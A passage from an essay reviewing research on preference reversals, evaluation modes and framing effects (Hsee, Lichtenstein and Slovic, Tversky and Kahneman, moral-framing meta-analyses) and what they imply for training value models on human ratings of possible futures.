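Students have little reason to think hard about the price of hypothetical dishes. List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, looked for the same effect among people who trade baseball cards. One package contained 10 valuable cards, and the other contained 10 valuable cards plus 3 less valuable ones. According to Sunstein, inexperienced traders would pay more for the 10-card package when they saw only one package, but more for the 13-card package when they saw both. Experienced traders showed the same reversal, but less strongly.

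Experienced traders have a better idea of what a package is worth, so the weaker effect among them fits Hsee's remark about the ice cream business. This doesn't prove that experience weakened the effect, because people who last in a card market may have been better at valuing cards from the start. Still, the reversal persisted among people with both the knowledge and the motive to avoid it, and few raters of possible futures will have as much of either.

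Governments face this problem when they ask the public what an environmental improvement is worth. In *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?*, Alevy, List and Adamowicz (2010) point out that one common survey method presents goods together and another presents them in isolation. An agency's choice of method could therefore raise or lower the value placed on a wetland. Alevy and colleagues also connect judging goods together or separately with scope neglect.

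Some of the best evidence for joint evaluation comes from experiments on hiring. In experiments published in 2016, Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman had participants act as employers choosing people for a maths or a verbal task. The employers knew each candidate's gender and past performance on the task, and they earned more if the person they picked did well. Those who considered one candidate at a time could accept that person or take an unknown candidate from the pool instead. Their decisions tended to follow gender stereotypes, which favour men for maths and women for verbal tasks. Employers who compared two candidates chose mainly on past performance.

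This result fits Li and Hsee's finding that people who evaluate options separately give more weight to attributes that are easy to judge but hard to justify using. Unlike the dictionary and CD player studies, this experiment also has a clear standard of success, because the employers wanted good performance and past performance predicted it better than gender did. In this setting, joint evaluation made people both fairer and better at their task.

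### Differences that matter only side by side

Joint evaluation can also mislead people. Like the loudspeaker buyer, they may pay for a difference that they won't notice later. In *Distinction Bias* (2004), Hsee and Zhang predicted that people comparing options side by side would overestimate how much differences of degree affect their happiness, an error they called the distinction bias. For example, the difference between a salary of $60,000 and one of $70,000 stands out when the two are compared, but does little to the happiness of someone who has only one of them. People should be less prone to exaggerate differences that cross a neutral point, such as between winning and losing money or between an interesting job and a tedious one, because they notice these even with nothing to compare.

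In the first study, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, on a scale from 1 to 9. Four other groups each considered one figure.

| Copies sold | Happiness, all four seen together | Happiness, one seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
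| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Raising sales from 80 copies to 240 added 5.20 points to people's ratings when they saw all the figures (joint evaluation), but only 0.72 when they saw just one (separate evaluation). Going from 0 to 80 copies added only 1.68 points in joint evaluation but 4.96 in separate evaluation. Selling 80 copies is good news on its own but disappointing next to 240. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's letter grade, which students know how to judge, the two sets of ratings were nearly the same.

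Asking people to choose between options would distort the results further. Nearly everyone would presumably choose 240 sales over 160, and 80 over none. The Bradley-Terry model turns shares of choices into score differences, so it would give the two pairs similar gaps. In the separate ratings, the second gap is 17 times the first.

The table alone doesn't show that the joint predictions were wrong, because part of the difference could come from how people use the scale, as in the study where 9 seemed larger than 221. People who rate four scenarios on one scale tend to spread out their ratings, and the averages here cover nearly the whole range from 1 to 9. Hsee and Zhang therefore also measured experience by having students read 10 or 25 words that were either positive, such as "love", or negative, such as "hatred". Students who compared all four tasks predicted that reading 25 negative words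 would make them less happy than reading 10 (3.33 against 4.00). Students who read one list reported almost identical feelings after 25 negative words and 10 (4.64 against 4.62). Those who imagined a single task answered much like those who did it, which suggests that comparison, rather than a failure of imagination, caused the error.

Their third study best addresses the worry about scales, because it included a real choice. Students at a Chinese university could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of those who chose for themselves, 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate, as did 65% of those asked to choose for another student and make that person as happy as possible. But among students who were given one combination without knowing about the other, those who wrote about a success were much happier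 than those who wrote about a failure (2.41 against −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4). The size of the chocolate made no detectable difference to how much they enjoyed it.

In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated the first two studies with 824 online participants. The poem study replicated, including the finding that people don't exaggerate the difference between no sales and 80 sales. The word study, in which participants now copied and pasted the words, didn't replicate. People who compared the tasks no longer consistently overestimated the effect of a longer list. FORRT's replication database entry, *Distinction Bias*, lists this as the only replication attempt and its outcome as mixed.

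The split result matters because the half that failed is the one with a real task. It is fairly safe to say that people rate hypothetical scenarios further apart when they see them together. It is less certain that this makes them mispredict what someone will feel, and the support for that claim now comes largely from the chocolate study, which Anvari and colleagues did not repeat. But copying and pasting words may be too dull a task to produce much happiness or unhappiness, so the failure doesn't count heavily against the theory.

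### Which mode to trust

In the paper on ice cream and dinnerware, Hsee argues that joint evaluation is better for finding the option with the higher objective quality, while separate evaluation may be better for predicting satisfaction. He imagines a novelist who has written two versions of a book and asks a critic which to publish. The critic may share the readers' taste exactly and still recommend the version they would enjoy less, because the critic reads both versions and they will read only one.

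Sunstein argues that neither mode is reliable in general. Joint evaluation provides more information, but only about one particular alternative, and the contrast with that alternative can distort judgment. His main target is the view that this extra information must make joint evaluation better. People judging an option separately may ignore something important because they can't judge it, while people comparing options may give too much weight to something that is easy to compare but makes little difference to anyone's life. For example, a student who chooses a dictionary with a torn cover because it has twice as many entries has to put up with the cover, and doesn't benefit from the additional words if they never look them up.

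Sunstein also points out that sellers can exploit both errors. A seller whose product will be judged alone can display a good feature that buyers understand and leave the bad one as an obscure number. A seller who expects a comparison can emphasize a dimension that looks important and on which the product wins, whether or not buyers would ever notice the difference. Someone who writes descriptions of futures for raters can influence their judgments in the same ways without intending to. If every pair differs in population and few differ in how people spend their days, raters will mostly compare the futures on population.

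Sunstein recommends choosing the mode of evaluation to suit its purpose, and he thinks joint evaluation is often better in law and policy. In one of his examples, people will pay about the same for a fund for dolphin breeding grounds as for a programme to detect skin cancer in farm workers when they see each separately, but far more for the cancer programme when they see both. A donor with a fixed budget is choosing between the two, so an answer given without the comparison leaves out part of the decision. On this reasoning, a value model that ranks futures for a decision maker should be trained mainly on comparisons, while one that predicts how good life would be for the inhabitants should be trained mainly on separate ratings. This is hard to apply because a single score usually has to serve both purposes.

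Sunstein adds that global evaluation, in which people judge options against the full range of possibilities, would sometimes be much better than judging them together or one at a time, though it is often not feasible. It seems especially hard for futures, since nobody can list all the possibilities. Showing raters a few more options is not the same as global evaluation. The students with the poem book drew such sharp distinctions between 80, 160 and 240 sales when they saw four scenarios at once.

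In the ice cream study, Hsee could call one answer wrong because 8 ounces is more than 7. Developers could look for similar pairs of futures, where one has everything good in the other plus something more, and check that the addition never lowers a model's score. This test would catch the dinnerware error where people agree that the addition is an improvement, such as curing a disease without making anyone worse off. It wouldn't settle the case of the extra billion people with good but not excellent lives, because philosophers disagree about whether adding them makes a future better.

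## Experiments on choosing, pricing and rating the same options

In the dictionary and dinnerware studies, everyone answered with a price, so the reversals came from whether people saw one option or both. An older line of research varies the type of answer instead. People choose between two options and also price each one, and they often choose one option but put a higher price on the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

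| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

The expected value is the average result over many plays, so the two bets are worth almost the same in the long run. In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safer bet about half the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Most students (127, or 73%) reversed their preference in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, later pricing the long shot higher.

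A second experiment asked for buying prices instead, and a third had 14 students play the bets for real money. These are the shares of choices that the prices later contradicted:

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 51% | 27% |
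| Selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness alone can't explain why these figures are so lopsided. Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled students who each truly preferred one bet but sometimes reported the wrong one, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. If half the students preferred the safer bet, the two kinds of contradiction would be equally common whatever the error rates, but in the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses. No other split fits either. To fit the data, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, where p is the share who truly prefer the safer bet, and that product can't exceed 0.25. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern either, because students felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the rest.

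A person who answers this way can lose money without playing a bet. Suppose she prices the long shot at $7 and the safer bet at $4, but picks the safer bet when choosing between them. An experimenter sells her the long shot for $7, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys that back for $4. She is $3 poorer, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic pointed out the inconsistency to 11 of the 14 students who had played for money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more only after hearing about this "money pump". Two refused to change anything, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings.

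### Economists try to remove the effect

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Slovic recounts that they listed 13 criticisms and possible artefacts that would make the reversals irrelevant to economics. For example, participants might have had too little reason to think, set selling prices out of a habit of bargaining, or behaved oddly because psychologists were running the study. Grether and Plott offered special incentives, controlled for income and order effects, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the experiments. The reversals persisted, and Grether and Plott reported that incentives made them stronger, though economists have since disputed the measure behind that comparison.

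Another team of sceptics raised the stakes and made one bet in a pair worth more on average than the other. Another sceptic, the economist Robert Reilly, placed the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. He got somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott, but still a substantial number. In 2022 Li and Loomes wrote that researchers had replicated the effect since its discovery half a century earlier, and that the opposite reversal was still relatively rare.

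### Circular preferences or mismatched methods

A reversal could mean that a person's preferences are intransitive, so that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It could also mean that her preferences are transitive but the price she states for a bet differs from the amount of cash she would value equally.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated these explanations by adding a fixed sum of money to the options. Take the person who chose the safer bet but priced it at $4 and the long shot at $7, and let the fixed sum be $5. She now chooses between $5 and each bet, and her two choices show what went wrong:

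| Long shot or $5? | Safer bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | Preferences run in a circle |
| $5 | $5 | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safer bet | She underpriced the safer bet |
| $5 | Safer bet | She did both |

Between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals, which is the usual rate. Only 10% of those reversals were intransitive. The other 90% came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, and overpricing the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. "Overpricing" here means only that people priced the long shot higher than their choices implied. It doesn't mean that the choices were right and the prices wrong.

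No set of scores can represent preferences that run in a circle. But if people's choices mostly avoid such circles, a value model trained on choices can fit them well, and one trained on prices can fit the prices well, even though the two rank the options differently. Testing each model on new answers of the kind it was trained on would not reveal the disagreement, so a good fit does not establish what a model's scores mean.

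### Why the answers differ

One explanation, called scale compatibility, is that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and winnings are both in dollars, so people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for everything else, usually not far enough. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students multiplied the win by its probability and ignored the possible loss. For the pair above, that shortcut alone puts the long shot well ahead, at $5.28 compared with $3.96 for the safer bet. People choosing between the bets have no such starting point, because they can compare them directly on each attribute.

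Across the 49 pairs in the buying-price experiment, a bigger win on the long shot increased the number of people who priced it higher but had no effect on how many chose it. A bigger loss reduced the number who chose the long shot but did not affect prices.

Slovic also reviews several tests of the compatibility explanation's predictions beyond ordinary bets. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass instead of money, as they should if matching units cause part of the effect. Reversals also appeared when there was no risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher immediate cash value on the later one. In an experiment that tracked what people looked at on a screen, those who reversed spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs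 when pricing than when choosing.

The 24% that remained with non-money prizes suggests that matching units are not the only cause. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) proposed the prominence effect, mentioned earlier as a rival to evaluability. On this account, the most important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching, a task in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally good. In one problem, road safety programme X would save more lives than the alternative, but at a higher cost per life saved. When people had to choose, 67% picked X. Other participants did the matching task with the same two programmes, and their preferences were inferred from their answers. For example, if someone answered that the programmes would be equally good if X cost $40 million, the answer implied that they would reject X at its actual cost of $55 million. Inferred this way,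 only 4% favoured X.

Tversky and his co-authors suggest that people tend to choose by a simple rule, such as picking the option that is better on the most important attribute. The rule is easy to apply and defend, since few people want to explain why they let someone die to save money. In matching, people have to state how much money a life is worth to them, and the amounts they give are much lower than their choices imply.

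Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing, or when saying how strongly they preferred one option, than when matching or giving a money value. When people rated the options, the frequency fell in between. Some developers ask raters how much better one answer is than another, hoping for more detail than a plain choice gives, but this evidence suggests that raters still weight the attributes as they would when choosing.

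Suppose one future is slightly freer and another is much more comfortable. If raters consider freedom more important, they will tend to choose the freer future, perhaps by a wide margin. Asking the same raters how much extra comfort would make up for the lost freedom could well produce the opposite ranking. A value model trained on the choices would predict that people will hardly trade freedom for comfort, even though many of them would if asked how much comfort they would need in return.

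### Clean air and better cameras

Environmental policy has faced this problem for decades, because governments often need a value for things that nobody buys. *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values* (Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods such as cameras and video recorders. People tended to favour the consumer goods when they stated what they would pay for each improvement, but clean air when they chose between the two. One version of the choice question was "For which of the two improvements would you pay more?", so people could say they would pay more for cleaner air and then state a higher amount for a better camera.

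When participants compared cleaner air with a computer upgrade, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the upgrade. Slovic explains this by both mechanisms, since people can give nobler reasons for choosing clean air, and computers have familiar prices that suggest a large number. An agency that relied on stated payments would therefore tend to value clean air less than one that let people choose. The experiment has no independent measure of what clean air is worth, so it can't show whether the first agency would undervalue it or the second would overvalue it.

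Prices can also mislead when people object to the question. Schulze, McClelland and colleagues (1993), in *Improving Accuracy and Reducing Cost of Environmental Benefit Assessments*, note that as many as a third of respondents may refuse to name a payment or answer zero in protest. A woman who doesn't own a car may say she would pay nothing for cleaner air because the polluters should pay. If asked what compensation she would accept for dirtier air, she may refuse any sum. A model that took her zero at face value would count her as indifferent to air quality, even though she cares too much about it to put a price on it.

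### Separating the scale from the comparison

In the bet experiments, people chose between bets they saw together but priced bets they saw alone, so both the task and the presentation changed. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said that his assessment of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something", which sounds more like an effect of seeing the bet alone than of pricing it.

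In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004) independently varied the evaluation mode (separate or paired) and the response scale (choosing a gamble to play or setting a selling price). On both response scales, people preferred the riskier gambles when they evaluated them separately and the less risky ones when they evaluated them in pairs. The classic reversal between choosing and pricing disappeared when the evaluation mode was held constant.

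I doubt that result holds generally. If it did, half a century of research on choices and prices would mostly have been measuring the effect of comparison.

In the road safety problem, the people who chose a programme and the people who filled in a missing number all saw both programmes, yet 67% of one group and only 4% of the other favoured the same one. The response scale can therefore matter a great deal even when the comparison stays the same. Judgments of the salary offers to the two programmers reversed with no change of scale, so the comparison can matter too. Someone collecting judgments of futures would have to vary one while holding the other constant to know which had changed the answers.

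### Preferences built or discovered

These experiments are Slovic's main grounds for thinking that preferences are constructed when people are asked for them. People may start from a convenient number or look for a good reason to pick one option, and the question influences which number or reason comes to mind.

Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, defends the opposite view, which he calls the discovered preference hypothesis. He argues that people have coherent preferences but need incentives and practice to discover them. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question can be biased in many ways, but these biases should fade with experience.

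Market experiments give Plott some support. According to Slovic, two teams finally eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One team published its results in Grether and Cox (1996), *The preference reversal phenomenon*. Collins and James (2015) describe those results more modestly, as making reversals less frequent. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went about equally in both directions, as ordinary error would produce.

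These results don't show that the participants discovered a preference they already had. A money pump makes people lose money for being inconsistent, and they can become consistent either by lowering the price they put on the long shot or by starting to choose it. Better evidence for Plott would be that people who practised with different procedures ended up with the same ranking.

Schulze and colleagues take a position between the two. Following the survey researchers Schuman and Presser, they describe values as more or less "crystallized", depending on how much a person has already thought about them or acted on them. Wording and context should then matter less for familiar goods. They also describe an experiment with a bitter liquid, in which people said what they would pay to avoid tasting it:

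| Stage | Average payment | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| After reading a description | $2.60 | 15.80 |
| After tasting the liquid | $2.27 | 5.06 |
| In a real auction | $1.95 | 5.23 |

The variance fell only after people had tasted the liquid, and the auction did not reduce it further. The average fell too, and Schulze and colleagues attribute much of that fall to the fact that nobody can offer less than zero. Suppose avoiding the liquid is worth $1 to everyone, but half the people overestimate this by $3 and half underestimate it by $3. Their answers are $4 and $0, because nobody can answer −$2, so the errors don't cancel and the average is $2. A rating scale has limits at both ends, so the same problem would pull the average ratings of very good and very bad futures towards the middle.

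Raters of distant futures never get past the first stage, because they only read a description of a future and never live in it or find out that they misjudged it. If Plott is right, they may have stable preferences about such futures but lack the experience they would need to discover them. Developers could still point out contradictions between a rater's choices and ratings, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with their students. This would make the answers more consistent without showing which ones were mistaken.

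In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommend accepting that surveys build values and building them carefully. They want survey designers to be architects rather than archaeologists, helping people consider each part of a complex question and then decide how much weight each part deserves. This gives designers considerable influence. Slovic describes a similar worry, raised by the philosopher Douglas MacLean, about doctors who help patients choose a treatment. If the conversation helps create the patient's preference, the doctor has to take part without taking over.

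## Experiments on logically equivalent wordings

The studies of choices and prices changed the question, but preferences can also reverse when only the description of the options changes, even if both descriptions report the same facts. The best-known case comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 students read how many people each programme would save, and another group of 155 read how many would die.

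| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved: chosen by 72% | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are: chosen by 28% |
| Deaths | 400 die: chosen by 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: chosen by 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, the other 400 die, so both groups seem to have had the same two programmes to choose from. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Either choice is defensible on its own, because both programmes save 200 people on average and a person may reasonably like or dislike the gamble. But the wording changed which one most people chose. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the first group's choices would score the certain programme 0.94 higher than the risky one, and a model trained on the second group's choices would score it 1.27 lower.

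### The prospect-theory account

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their 1979 theory of how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. "Saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 people die, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one at which everyone is alive, so every death is a loss.

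Under the theory, each further gain or loss also matters a little less than the one before. In a later version, the value of a gain of x is x^0.88 and the value of a loss of x is −2.25 × x^0.88. Saving 200 people is then worth 106 and saving 600 is worth 278, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 93, less than the certain programme. For deaths, leaving out the factor of 2.25, which applies to both options, 400 deaths count for 195 and 600 deaths for 278. A two-thirds chance of 600 deaths therefore counts for 186, which makes the gamble less bad than 400 certain deaths.

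The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for losses to hurt more than equal gains please. Here it multiplies the values of both programmes equally, so it can't affect which one people choose, although people often cite it as the cause of the reversal. In prospect theory, people also give moderate and high probabilities too little weight. This makes a chance of saving everyone less attractive and a chance of losing everyone less frightening, which also favours the sure programme when outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

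Taken literally, prospect theory predicts that everyone will choose the certain programme under one wording and nobody will under the other. Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that about a quarter of participants in each version go against this prediction, and that the theory does not predict how much choices will vary.

Framing can lead people to choose a plainly worse option, not just tip those who have no strong view between two defensible programmes. Tversky and Kahneman showed this with another problem, in which they gave 150 students two decisions at the same time. In the first, 84% took a sure $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Most students (73%) made both choices, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The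 two options they turned down amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Only 3% chose that pair. When 86 other students saw the two combinations already added up, all of them picked the better one.

Wording can also make a reduction in risk look like the removal of a risk. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut a person's chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as working perfectly against one of two equally common strains. Similarly, raters would probably favor a policy that halves the risk of human extinction more if it were described as eliminating one of two equally likely causes.

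### Gambles and single attributes

Researchers call the disease problem risky-choice framing because participants choose between a certain option and a gamble. Attribute framing changes how a single quality of one thing is described, such as whether ground beef is called 80% lean or 20% fat. No gamble is involved, so prospect theory's account of attitudes to risk doesn't apply. The usual explanation is that a positive word brings positive associations to mind.

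Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, tested both kinds of framing on 52 German-speaking students. For attribute framing, each student played a manager deciding whether to approve a project team's request for more money. When they read that exactly 30 of the team's last 50 projects had succeeded, 92.3% approved the request. When they read that exactly 20 of the 50 had failed, 65.4% approved it.

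The two kinds of framing may be more alike than they seem. Kühberger describes an experiment in which people evaluated each option of a disease-type problem on its own. The wording changed their evaluation of the certain option but had little effect on that of the risky one, whose description mentions both a good and a bad outcome under either wording. This suggests that much of the effect in the disease problem is attribute framing of the certain option. If so, people who rate one future at a time would be exposed to the same effect, even when no gamble is involved.

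The effect in the disease problem is among the more reliable findings in psychology. Kühberger reports an effect size of d = 0.60 from the Many Labs project, which pooled results from many laboratories regardless of outcome, and a nearly identical figure from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. In another project, which varied the topic, the numbers and the probabilities, responses to the two wordings differed by an average of about 26 percentage points.

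There is less evidence on attribute framing, but one meta-analysis of 25 studies of food suggests that its effect depends on what people are asked about. Positive wording improved attitudes to the food by a d of 0.82 but raised intentions by only 0.05. The answers used to train value models are more like attitudes than intentions. Kühberger also found little sign of a third effect, goal framing, in which a message stresses either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it.

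All of these differ from emphasis framing, which presents an issue by drawing attention to different aspects of it. For example, government help for the poor can be described as a humanitarian act or as public spending. Those descriptions aren't logically equivalent, so a person who responds differently to them hasn't contradicted herself. Many differences between two accounts of the same future will be differences of emphasis.

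### Killing one or saving five

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, looked for framing effects in moral dilemmas where one group of people or another must die. In their first study, half the participants read the dilemmas in a "kill" wording and half in a "save" wording that described the same outcomes. The wording strongly influenced how participants resolved the dilemmas.

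One dilemma was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen and a lever would divert it onto a track with one person on it. According to *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016), people were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the wording was about saving the five than when it was about killing the one. Both outcomes were certain, so attitudes to risk can't explain the difference.

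However, one wording mentions the five survivors and the other mentions the victim, so the effect may come partly from emphasis, even though every participant knew that five people would live and one would die. From this study and a second one on order, Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that the effects were not always large and did not always appear.

### A meta-analysis of moral judgments

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 109 published articles reporting 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with a negative description of the same outcomes. In studies where different people read the two versions, the average effect was d = 0.50 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.57).

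McDonald and colleagues then checked whether the effect depended on the kind of scenario or participant:

| Comparison | First group (d) | Second group (d) | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lives at risk or not | 0.51 | 0.43 | No |
| Original disease problem or any other scenario | 0.55 | 0.46 | Yes |
| Original disease problem or a modified version of it | 0.54 | 0.53 | No |
| Students or non-students | 0.52 | 0.46 | No |
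| In person or online | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |

Only 25 of the effect sizes came from scenarios with no human lives at risk, so the first comparison could easily have missed a real difference. McDonald and colleagues couldn't test for an effect of gender because too many studies left it out, or for an effect of certainty because most effect sizes came from scenarios with one certain option and one gamble.

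In the nineteen articles that showed both wordings to the same people, the average d was 0.67. These studies use the within-person version of d, which usually comes out larger than the between-group version, so the 0.67 doesn't mean that framing is stronger within one person. If people's two answers correlated at about 0.72, a between-group d of 0.50 would become a within-person d of 0.67 with no difference in the underlying effect.

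The published studies probably overstate the effect. Small studies with weak results were scarce, and suspiciously many results were only just significant at the usual 5% level. McDonald and colleagues used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies until small studies are as likely to fall below the average as above it. After they added 93, the estimate fell to 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28. At that estimate, a random reader of the favourable wording has a 56% chance of giving a higher answer than a random reader of the other wording, down from 64%.

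For the disease problem, 0.22 is almost certainly too low. Many Labs had no unpublished failures to correct for and still found 0.60, and Kühberger cites a 2018 meta-analysis of framing that found 0.52 after its own correction. The right figure for other moral questions is less clear. About 85% of the effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues collected came from the disease problem or a modified version of it, so their average is fairly weak evidence of how wording affects judgments of, say, promises or punishments. Descriptions of possible futures may not resemble either of those.

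### How many judgments a frame changes

The meta-analysis was part of a philosophical dispute. Moral intuitionists hold that some moral judgments are justified without a supporting argument. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, has argued that framing effects make such judgments too unreliable to be justified without one.

Demaree-Cotton replied that the argument depends on how often framing changes people's answers, and proposed a way to measure this. If 90% of people call an action right under one wording and 20% do under another, she takes the 70-point difference to mean a 70% chance that a randomly chosen person would have answered differently under the other wording. McDonald and colleagues report that she used this method to conclude that framing leaves about 80% of judgments unchanged, which would make moral intuitions fairly reliable.

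McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups gives only the minimum share of people who would change their answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 60% of one group and 40% of another call an action right, the share who would change could be as low as 20%, or as high as 100% if 60% went from right to wrong and 40% from wrong to right. In the disease problem, the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 94%. Demaree-Cotton's figure is correct only if nobody changes their answer in the direction opposite to the overall shift. That is plausible for lives and deaths, but comparing two separate groups can't show it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore gave both wordings to the same people and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

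The two sides also counted different studies. Demaree-Cotton left out experiments that asked people for a choice or a preference instead of a moral judgment, which seems to exclude the disease problem. McDonald and colleagues counted medical decisions made on behalf of others as moral judgments, and the disease problem made up most of their evidence. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) had already criticised a similar claim by the philosopher Joshua May that frames affect only a minority of judgments. They argued that even his estimates would cast serious doubt on moral judgments.

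For a value model trained on many people's pooled answers, the difference between groups is the more useful number, because it measures the bias that remains after opposite changes cancel. But counting changed verdicts misses some of the effect on ratings. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that even if people's moral intuitions are fairly stable, framing may change how strong they are. If someone calls an action wrong under both wordings but rates it 2 under one and 4 under the other, her verdict hasn't changed, but the model is trained on two different scores.

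### Whether "200" means "exactly 200"

All of this assumes that the descriptions are equivalent. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that most participants don't read them that way. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, so as many as 600 may survive. Read the same way, "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will, so no more than 200 can survive. Someone who reads the numbers this way has good reason to take the certain option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

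In an experiment published in 2014, Mandel gave participants a scenario about 600 people in a war-torn region and asked how they had understood the number in the certain option. Of the participants, 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who answered "at least". Other participants read a full description, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", and only 24% of them answered "at least". When both options were fully described, the wording had no effect on choices.

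Mandel also describes a version that includes a reason for the number, namely that only 200 doses of vaccine are available. Most people then took "200 saved" to mean at most 200 and "400 die" to mean at least 400. Those two statements are equivalent, and an earlier study that included this reason found no framing effect.

The simplest test of Mandel's explanation is to add the word "exactly". When he did so, the shares choosing the certain option under the two wordings changed from 58% and 26% to 59% and 43%. This halved the gap, but he had only about 38 people in each group, so a change of that size could easily be chance. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. In his two most recent classes, 63%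 chose to save exactly 200 people and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die.

Claus and Walch found a framing effect with "exactly" too. Under the positive wording, 51.9% chose the certain option, compared with 34.6% under the negative wording. Claus and Walch also argue that Mandel's participants may have picked the reading of the number that justified their choice, because he asked them how they had read it straight after they chose. In a 2022 experiment, Claus put unrelated tasks between the two questions. Of the participants, 79% said they had read the number as exact, and the framing effect appeared both among them and among the rest.

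In a second experiment, Claus and Walch compared the German equivalents of "at most" and "up to", which set the same upper limit. If people cared only about the range of possible numbers, both phrases should reverse the usual effect, because at most 200 survivors is worse than at most 400 deaths. "At most" did reverse it, but "up to" produced the usual effect. It sounds natural to call it good that up to 200 people will be saved, but odd to call it good that at most 200 will be. So people respond to something in the wording besides the range of numbers.

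### Telling people the other half

The usual disease problem has another gap. One version of the certain option leaves out the 400 people who die, and the other leaves out the 200 who survive. Several earlier studies found that the framing effect disappeared when both options were fully described, as Mandel did, but most had fewer than 100 participants reading the full descriptions. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this on 1,697 American adults. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. DeKay varied both the wording and which outcomes the descriptions mentioned. The table gives the share of choices that went to the risky option:

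| Outcomes mentioned | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| The usual versions, with the certain option half described | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Everything, for both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Certain option's good side, risky option's bad side | 11.3% | 20.7% |
| Certain option's bad side, risky option's good side | 62.0% | 82.3% |

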